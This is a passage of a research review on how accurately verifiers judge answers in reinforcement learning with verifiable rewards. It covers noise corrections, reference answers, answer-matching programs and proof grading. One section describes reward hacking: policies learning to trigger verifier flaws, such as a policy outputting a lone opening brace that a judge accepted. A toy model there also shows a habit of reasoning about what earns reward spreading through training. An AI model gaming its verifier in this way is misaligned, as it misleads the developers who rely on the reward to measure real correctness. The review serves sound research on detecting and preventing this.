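It also narrows the choice among correct methods. In their model, a method's share of the correct group grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With two correct methods at 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first method's share grows and the second method eventually disappears. A pass/fail verifier can't prevent this, even if the rarer method is more elegant or general, because it gives both methods a reward of 1.

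Real policies carry over what they learn from one question to others. A method that a policy learns on easy questions may help it with a hard one, so it may begin to sample correct answers that it never sampled before. But sharing can also do harm. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models strategies that a policy shares across questions and proves that, once strategies specialize, every update that raises average accuracy must lower success on some question.

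For example, strategy A always solves questions 1 and 2 but never question 3, while strategy B solves only question 3. A policy that picks each strategy half the time gets 50% of its answers right. If training with an error-free verifier raises A's share to 90%, accuracy rises to 63%. But the average chance of solving a question at least once in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to 88%, because the policy now rarely tries strategy B, the only one that solves question 3.

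### When correct answers are rare

On hard questions, even a good verifier can hand out most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, the verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts, and it accepts 5% of wrong ones. J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Out of 10,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Wrong | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

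The verifier accepts 590 attempts, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are correct.

The model still predicts learning because rejections also count. Each of the 495 wrong attempts that pass has an advantage of +3.99, and each of the 9,405 that fail has an advantage of −0.25. The average advantage is −0.04 for wrong attempts and +3.78 for correct ones. If errors are random, any particular wrong method fails 19 times out of 20, and those small penalties slightly outweigh its occasional reward.

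A J of 0.9 nevertheless overstates how good this verifier is. At a 1% success rate, the advantage gap is 3.82, compared with 10.05 for a perfect verifier, so learning runs at 38% of full speed rather than the 90% that J alone suggests. The gap is smaller because false positives make up most of the accepted attempts and raise σ. The verdict also carries less than half as much information about correctness as a perfect verifier's would, 0.04 bits instead of 0.08.

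The cancellation also happens only on average, over many groups. With a perfect verifier, about 92% of groups of eight would contain no success and contribute nothing. With this verifier, 39% of groups have mixed verdicts, but in about four out of five of those it has accepted only wrong answers, so the group pushes the policy in a useless direction.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the verifier's error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that random errors cancel on average. The backward correction, which El Mansouri and colleagues adapt from research on mislabeled training data, replaces the observed reward r with

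$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. In the rare-success example, an accepted attempt now gets 0.95/0.9 = 1.056 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.9 = −0.056. A correct attempt passes 95% of the time, so its average reward is exactly 1. A wrong attempt passes 5% of the time, and its average is exactly 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling, so the correction leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

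The correction fixes the average reward but leaves individual verdicts as wrong as before, so in the example 495 wrong attempts still get a high reward. In Dr. GRPO, if error rates are the same for every question, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method as effectively a change in learning rate. The larger advantages still matter when a penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point. But the correction also amplifies random variation, because at J = 0.1 the rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 10 instead of 1.

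The formula needs both error rates, and measuring them requires answers already known to be correct or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how many are sufficient, a number that grows as 1/J² and so is largest for the worst verifiers. To estimate J within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, about 1,100 correct and 1,100 wrong answers are enough at J = 0.9. At J = 0.1, the sufficient number rises to about 88,000 of each.

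The examples should also resemble the policy's own answers. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct code, and a verifier may catch these errors more or less often than a policy's own mistakes. They also used the same pair of error rates for every question, although their theory allows the rates to vary by question.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related method, the forward correction, that needs only the false negative rate. Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to another verifier. But when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. These labeling errors depended on the question, which the formula doesn't allow for.

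### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The prediction for rare successes no longer holds if the accepted wrong answers have something in common. Suppose all 495 begin with the same phrase, and the verifier accepts every answer that begins with it. At the start of training, the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, and J is still 0.90. But a wrong answer with the phrase now passes every time, so no rejections offset its reward.

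In a simple model, the share of each kind of attempt grows at a rate equal to its average reward minus the average over all attempts. Wrong answers with the phrase receive a reward of 1, correct answers (which in this example never contain it) receive 0.95, and other wrong answers receive 0. The share of correct answers first rises from 1% to about 12.5%, as both rewarded kinds displace the unrewarded answers. It then falls toward zero because wrong answers with the phrase receive slightly more reward than correct ones.

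Accuracy peaks when 95% of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase. At that point the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so J has fallen to zero. In this example, J gives the direction of learning at each moment, but its initial value doesn't predict the outcome because the policy's learning changes the error rate.

If correct answers can contain the phrase too, accuracy stalls but doesn't necessarily collapse. Every answer with the phrase earns a reward of 1, right or wrong, so once the policy always uses it, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

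Egashira and colleagues propose a measure that helps tell these cases apart. They take the attempts that contain a trigger, score them with the ground truth instead of the faulty verifier, and average their advantages:

$$C = \text{average true advantage of attempts containing the trigger}$$

In a group of eight attempts with two correct, each correct attempt has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong attempt has C = +0.58, and a trigger that appears only in wrong attempts has C = −0.58. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, common triggers tended to cause collapse when C was negative and a plateau when C was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C usually faded, while rare ones with a positive C could spread along with the correct answers they accompanied.

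This pattern is useful, but it isn't yet a theory like the one for random errors, because it gives no equation for how fast a trigger spreads or where accuracy will end up. Computing C also requires the ground truth and a known trigger, and developers who had both could fix the verifier instead.

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. An existing proof shows that GRPO improves on the starting model, and they point out that it holds for any pass/fail reward. The proof therefore guarantees that the verifier will accept more answers, which means more correct answers only if the policy can't raise acceptance in some other way.

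*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how training can reinforce a general habit of reasoning about what will earn reward. This habit can earn reward in many training environments, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only there. In the model, even if the habit is very rare at the start, it can become dominant when the environments are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. The model doesn't predict whether a particular policy will find a particular flaw in its verifier.

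## Measured accuracy of verifiers with a reference answer

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the labels on a fixed set of answers, each marked correct or wrong. To measure the effect of a reference answer, they run the same verifier on the same answers with and without the reference. The labels often come from the same answer key that supplies the reference. The test then measures how well the verifier applies the key, and mistakes in the key don't lower the verifier's measured accuracy.

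### The same judges with and without the key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which are still experimental. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed every correct answer from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems were built on the open model Qwen3-14B, each with a different way of looking up information. They produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

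Three judges graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, they saw the computed answer and a rule for how close to it the system's answer had to be. In the second, they saw up to eight passages of text that the system had retrieved and, for one system, its database queries and their results. In the third, they saw only the question and the system's answer.

Han and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Raw agreement would be misleading here because a judge that rejected every answer would agree with 79.6% of the labels. The J column is calculated from the two error rates.

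| Judge | Material shown | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.29 |
| | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.13 |
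| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

The smallest judge did better with the reference answer than Claude Opus did without it. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-14B performed close to chance, and both small judges gave first place to the system that looked nothing up, which was right only 4.2% of the time.

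Retrieved material hardly helped Opus, because it can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages. On questions about comparisons and trends, Opus without the reference did no better than chance. It also accepted 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper, and 30% when it had the passages. Such papers report many devices, and a wrong answer often gives a number that the paper reports for a different device.

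The overall figures overstate how well the judges did without a reference. The system that could query the database got 52.6% of its answers right, far more than any other system, so a judge could raise its overall J just by favoring answers that looked like that system's. Among that system's answers alone, Opus without the reference accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones and, by implication, about 84% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.38 instead of 0.58. The lower figure is more relevant to GRPO, where all the attempts in a group come from one policy. When Opus could see the queries, it noticed, for example, that some computed a mean instead of a median, and it accepted fewer of the wrong answers: 26.0%, compared with 0.8% when it had the reference.

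Part of the advantage may come from the closeness rule, which the judges saw only when they were given the reference. The questions also come from templates in one field, and few judges could answer them without help.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a broader set of 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question had one correct and one wrong answer from a language model, and at least two people labeled every answer. Eleven of twelve judges were more accurate with the reference, by 5.6 to 19.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B rose from 78.9% to 95.8%. Because half the answers were correct, this means J rose from 0.58 to 0.92. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference (81.1%) was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it (80.2%), although the larger model has more than 100 times as many parameters.

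The smallest judge, Llama-3.2-1B, was the exception, scoring 44% either way. Even strong judges sometimes fail to recognize a match, for instance when an answer lists the right values in a different order or leaves an expression unsimplified.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it when given the reference answer, barely above the 70.9% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. The best judges reached 87.9%. These scores are weak evidence of how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the set contains only disputed cases.

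### References for open-ended tasks

A reference can also help when no single answer is correct. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with human choices on five datasets. The tasks included following instructions, conversation and summarization. GPT-4o, a stronger model than most of the judges, wrote the references.

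Neither the references nor better instructions did much alone:

| | No reference | Reference from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Detailed prompt | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The detailed prompt with a reference told judges to check facts against the reference and mark down extraneous content. Weaker judges generally gained more from the reference. With this prompt, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B got slightly worse. In *VerifyBench*, by contrast, the weakest judge gained nothing. A reference probably helps most when a judge lacks the knowledge to assess an answer but can still compare two texts.

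Shi and colleagues, who also used such judgments for training, found that human-edited references improved frontier judges on a set of deliberately misleading examples. The gains in the table come partly from a stronger model's help, which isn't available when the judge is already the strongest model.

### When many answers are acceptable

References can be useless or even harmful when a judge treats one acceptable answer as the standard for all the others. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in news summaries. The judge saw each summary alone, with a correct summary written by a person, with the original article, or with both. They also tested the judge on questions with one right answer, with a passage of background knowledge as the source.

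The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors the judge flagged and the share of correct material it did not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Extra material shown | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference and source | 0.618 | 0.903 |

Given the article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding the reference summary raised this to 70%, because the judge flagged correct sentences that the reference left out. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

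A judge that accepts only what the reference contains is less accurate when other answers are also acceptable. Suppose an article contains ten equally important facts and a good summary can mention any three. The judge will reject every invented fact, but also the 70% of true facts that are missing from the reference summary. Its J is 0.3, the share of acceptable facts that the reference covers. When a question has only one right answer, the reference covers it and J can reach 1.

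The result for summaries comes from one dataset and one judge. It also relies on a second model to decide whether each complaint pointed to a labeled error, although the four conditions ranked the same under a stricter matching rule. On the single-answer questions, part of the reference's advantage was automatic because the correct answers repeated the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

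References may have helped Shi's judges because their task was different. They could use the reference as a guide to overall quality and prefer one response without rejecting the other for differing from it. This can't be the whole explanation, since references also helped when the judges scored single responses. But a missing sentence is particularly weak evidence of a factual error.

### Judges that overrule the reference

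A judge may also ignore its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. Half of the answers matched the wrong reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when a random answer of the same type replaced the reference answer, and by 22 points when the replacement was plausible. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference did not contradict their own knowledge.

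Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the random replacements, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Changing the prompt was less effective. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

Rejecting an absurd reference could be good judgment in other settings, but it is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or out of date. Lee and colleagues tested only false replacements, so their figures don't measure how often judges reject a correct reference. This must have been rare in the solar cell study, where Opus with the reference rejected only 2.3% of the correct answers.

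### Programs that compare answers

Answer-matching programs cannot draw on knowledge of their own, and they make different mistakes from verifiers that can. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and people who checked 1,000 of the labels agreed closely with them.

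Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was above 99%. Recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepted, averaged 86%. The Hugging Face program's recall averaged about 93% across the four sets but was only 88% on the hardest. On general science questions, recall for the three programs was 35%, 47% and 58%. Programs typically fail by treating equivalent answers as different, such as 45° and π/4, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

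High precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and a program accepts 84 of the correct ones and one of the ten wrong ones. Its precision is 98.8%, but it accepts 10% of the wrong answers.

Recall was lower for stronger answering models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only those models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. One remedy is to send rejected answers to a language model for a second check. On the hardest mathematics set, a model trained to do this raised recall from 88% to 98%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%.

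*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, covering only rejected answers. A model attempted more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a matching program rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models that were given the reference answers both labeled 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

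The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate. If the other roughly 774,000 answers were all accepted and correct, the program rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, a false negative rate of about 10%. This is consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics.

Small changes to a checker's software can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A policy could learn to exploit this error, though a nearly correct answer may be as hard to find as the correct one.

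Accuracy also depends on the type of answer. The matching program that Yan and colleagues tested was 85.6% accurate on numbers, but only 55.0% on multiple-choice answers and 51.6% on text. Guessing would be 50% accurate on the same set.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the reference is wrong. Gupta and Joshi collect estimates of how common this is. Errors were found in about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems; about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions; and 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. These figures come from different kinds of audits, so they don't give a general error rate for answer keys.

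An answer key can also be wrong because the data behind it are wrong. Han and colleagues found 13 entries with efficiencies well above the record for their year, at least seven of them from papers on solar cells for indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 computed answers depended on such entries. Removing those six questions changed kappa by at most 0.005, but a model trained against their keys could still have been rewarded for wrong answers.

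When the reference answer to a free-text question is wrong, a matching program rejects every correct answer and accepts only answers that repeat the mistake. J on that question is therefore zero if the policy never makes the same mistake and negative if it sometimes does. A judge that overrules the reference answer could help. The two language models that Xu and colleagues used to recheck rejections also identified three questions with wrong reference answers.

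### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Without a reference, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the answers. Judges caught fewer errors when the answering model was stronger. In Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. A judge that rejects only 17% of wrong answers has a J of at most 0.17, even if it accepts every correct one.

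Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between question difficulty and the share of errors caught, so harder questions don't explain the fall. Difficulty did affect how often judges rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report rates of 0.6% for the easiest quarter of questions and 49.0% for the hardest.

The re-solving model predicts that judges will do better on questions they can solve themselves. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges working without a reference answer. On a broad set of exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91 on questions it could answer and 35 on the rest. This gap exaggerates the effect because the answering models tended to fail the same questions, and F1 falls when fewer answers are correct, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. All 11 judges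 leaned toward accepting answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

After accounting for whether the answers were correct, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and judging answers to it. The link was much stronger when each judge first wrote its own answer to use as the reference, which makes the judge behave more like the one in the re-solving model.

These results matter for training because the policy improves while the judge often stays the same. The judges in Zhou's experiment are old by late-2026 standards. Opus 5.5 caught 89% of the wrong solar cell answers without a reference, but those answers came from a much weaker model. A developer training a frontier policy may have no stronger model to use as the judge.

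### Answers that a fixed set doesn't contain

A verifier's error rate on a fixed test set depends on the answers in that set, and training changes the answers the verifier has to check. A flaw triggered by one answer in 10,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 2,000 answers. In a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 5.3 million attempts, it would appear about 530 times even if training did not make it more common.

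A verifier can score better on a fixed test set and still accept plainly wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge that had higher precision and recall than its original version on their fixed test. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to output a single opening brace, which this judge accepted as the answer to an arithmetic problem.

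## Measured accuracy of verifiers, human and machine, with worked steps

Worked steps let a verifier look for the place where the reasoning goes wrong. Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 4, whose solution is x = 5, and two students who both expand the bracket incorrectly:

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3x − 2 = x + 4 | 3x − 2 = x + 4 |
| Step 2 | 2x = 6 | 2x = 10 |
| Step 3 | x = 3 | x = 5 |

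Both students write −2 in step 1 where they should have −6. The first student's later steps follow correctly from this mistake, so finding it shows exactly what to fix. The second student makes another mistake in step 2 that happens to cancel the first, so the final answer is correct. A grader using only an answer key would give the second student full marks, because finding the mistakes requires reading the steps.

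Steps can also mislead, because a wrong step may read as smoothly as a right one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a language model had to find the angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then wrote that cosine is symmetric about 180° and so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Cosine does have that symmetry, but the correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), and the model's version leads to 28° instead of 152°. A hurried reader who remembers the symmetry could easily miss the error.

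### How researchers came to label steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in language models' solutions to grade-school problems. The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct and the rest as wrong, which gave 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

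The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model and compared it with a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were right. Each reward model helped to choose among 96 attempts at a problem:

| How the attempt was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
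| Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a lot, but the step labels added little. The raters disagreed too often for the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% to mean much.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step labels worked significantly better than final-answer labels on harder competition problems. Their step-trained model solved 78% of a sample of test problems, and they released its 800,000 training labels as PRM800K.

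The two results are compatible if step labels matter most where bad reasoning often reaches a right answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such errors. But for these models, if solutions to the hardest set had been graded only by final answer, about half of the rewards would have gone to flawed reasoning.

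Some step labels are wrong, including the roughly 20% of PRM800K labels mentioned earlier. A cheaper method, which uses no human annotators, labels a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. This method approves a bad step whenever the right answer follows anyway. On Zheng and colleagues' test, a process reward model trained this way scored 31.5 out of 100, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two models had different starting points, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

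Process reward models can respond to wording as well as logic. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain from such a model when researchers rephrased its answers.

### Finding the error and judging the answer

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Experts with doctoral-level training labeled the solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. The discarded solutions probably included many of the hardest to check, which would make the test easier than real use. The best verifier in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

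Those scores fell sharply on a newer test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Annotators spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support, or relied on an earlier mistake. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on the older test, scored 2.5 on the new one.

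GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions (J of about 0.79) but only 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted a flawed solution as correctly judged if the model flagged any step in it, even a correct one. GPT-5's score for locating errors was higher, at 76.7%, when it labeled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong as its answer.

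Weak verifiers mostly failed by approving nearly everything. In one case, Gemini had proved a claim at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. A mid-sized open model approved the step without mentioning this error.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a weak test, since the two shares would be equal for a model that simply approved every step. A higher share for checking shows only that a model checks better than it would by approving everything.

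A proof can still be valid despite a slip in notation, so the earliest error isn't always the one that matters. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Their set has 888 undergraduate and doctoral-exam level proofs written by language models. Verifiers gave a verdict with reasons, and a second model compared those reasons with the experts' notes. In the table, the J column is calculated from the two columns before it.

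| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 0.47 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked sound reasons. This does not affect the immediate pass/fail reward, which depends only on the verdict. It matters if a developer wants to use the verifier's criticism to fix the proof, or expects the verdict to stay right when the policy's writing changes.

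The figures don't mean that GPT-5.5 is a worse verifier than GPT-5, because GPT-5.5 was tested on more advanced proofs. Kong and colleagues also favored proofs on which a smaller verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so easy cases are missing.

GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected more valid proofs than Intern-S2, a much smaller model (95 compared with 17), but it accepted fewer invalid ones (112 compared with 251). In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

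Across 11 models, those better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on a matched set of 31 problems. But the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof-writing and overall checking ability was only 0.21. The re-solving model, in which a judge can only compare an answer with its own, predicts that better provers will reject more bad proofs, but not that they will reject more valid ones.

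### More effort and more passes

More reasoning helps a verifier. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for checking individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among many quick passes by a smaller model barely helped.

Kong and colleagues tried a stricter rule with a verifier they had trained, accepting a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. On 94 held-out proofs, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, and the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the passes had made independent errors, the rule would have rejected nearly every invalid proof but accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. The actual changes were small because a model that misses an error once usually misses it again.

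Other researchers change how a verifier reads the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that treats each step as unproven until it can fill in the details itself, and that double-checks any flaw it finds. In a test on 21 research-grade proofs, the agent failed to verify three valid ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The method found every error in a research paper more often than its baseline did, but it only matched the baseline on the olympiad proofs from *Hard2Verify*.

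### What the grader sees

Competition graders usually have a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points each part of the proof earns. For one 2025 US olympiad problem, a scheme gives one point for simplifying the problem and two for each of three later stages, and caps the score at five out of seven if the final lemma is flawed.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured what each of these materials contributes. Experts scored 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, and six language models scored the same proofs under four conditions. For five of the models, the table gives the share of scores within one point of the experts' score.

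| Grader | Proof alone | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |

When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. When given only the proof, every model scored proofs too high on average, by about 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

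The marking scheme helped far more than the reference solution, and most models graded slightly worse when given both than when given the scheme alone. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but not how much credit an incomplete attempt deserves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the schemes from the reference solutions, so the schemes already contained much of their useful information. However, the experts graded with the same schemes, so a model that follows a scheme will agree with them even where the scheme is questionable.

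Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found a smaller benefit. They planted errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, which gave 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Best model, proof alone | 0.53 |
| Best model, reference solution and marking scheme | below 0.70 |
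| Two experts | 0.76 |

The extra material raised the models' average agreement by only 0.06. Since the flawed proofs were altered copies of reference solutions, a line-by-line comparison should have exposed many of the errors. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the material, and Ospanov and colleagues report that such models often failed to follow the reference and made things up. The set of 48 proofs is small, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that a reference helps only a judge that can use it.

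Checking a proposed grade may be easier than choosing one. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7, then had the same model rate how fair each argument was, repeating the ratings for the most promising grades. Compared with the best majority vote, this method raised agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but agreement stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

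A single reference solution makes it hard to grade a proof that uses a different approach. *RefGrader* (2025) notes that a model that can't complete the attempted approach has no good way to decide how much partial credit the attempt deserves, even if it can solve the problem differently. Giving the grader several reference solutions in a multi-step process improved its grading substantially.

The same problem turned up in a university course. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave a solution the same quality rating 87% of the time. A language model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. It sometimes marked students down for not using the instructor's approach. It also tended to find real mistakes but penalize them more heavily than the assistants did. When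 the human graders disagreed with each other, it was mostly because one of them had missed an error. So a language model isn't always as lenient as the proof-alone results suggest, and its leniency may depend on whose proofs it grades and on its instructions.

Human experts remain the standard for grading proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic proof grader that is given both a reference solution and grading guidelines, but the paper's main results use human grades.

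### When people do the checking

People also struggle to check proofs they couldn't have written. Even with doctoral-level training, the annotators for *ProcessBench*, who only had to find mistakes, became hesitant and slow when they didn't know how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions. On the hardest problem set, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the correct solutions that stayed in the test but on only 48% of the flawed ones. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, could see a reference solution where one existed and could decline to grade a proof. They marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain.

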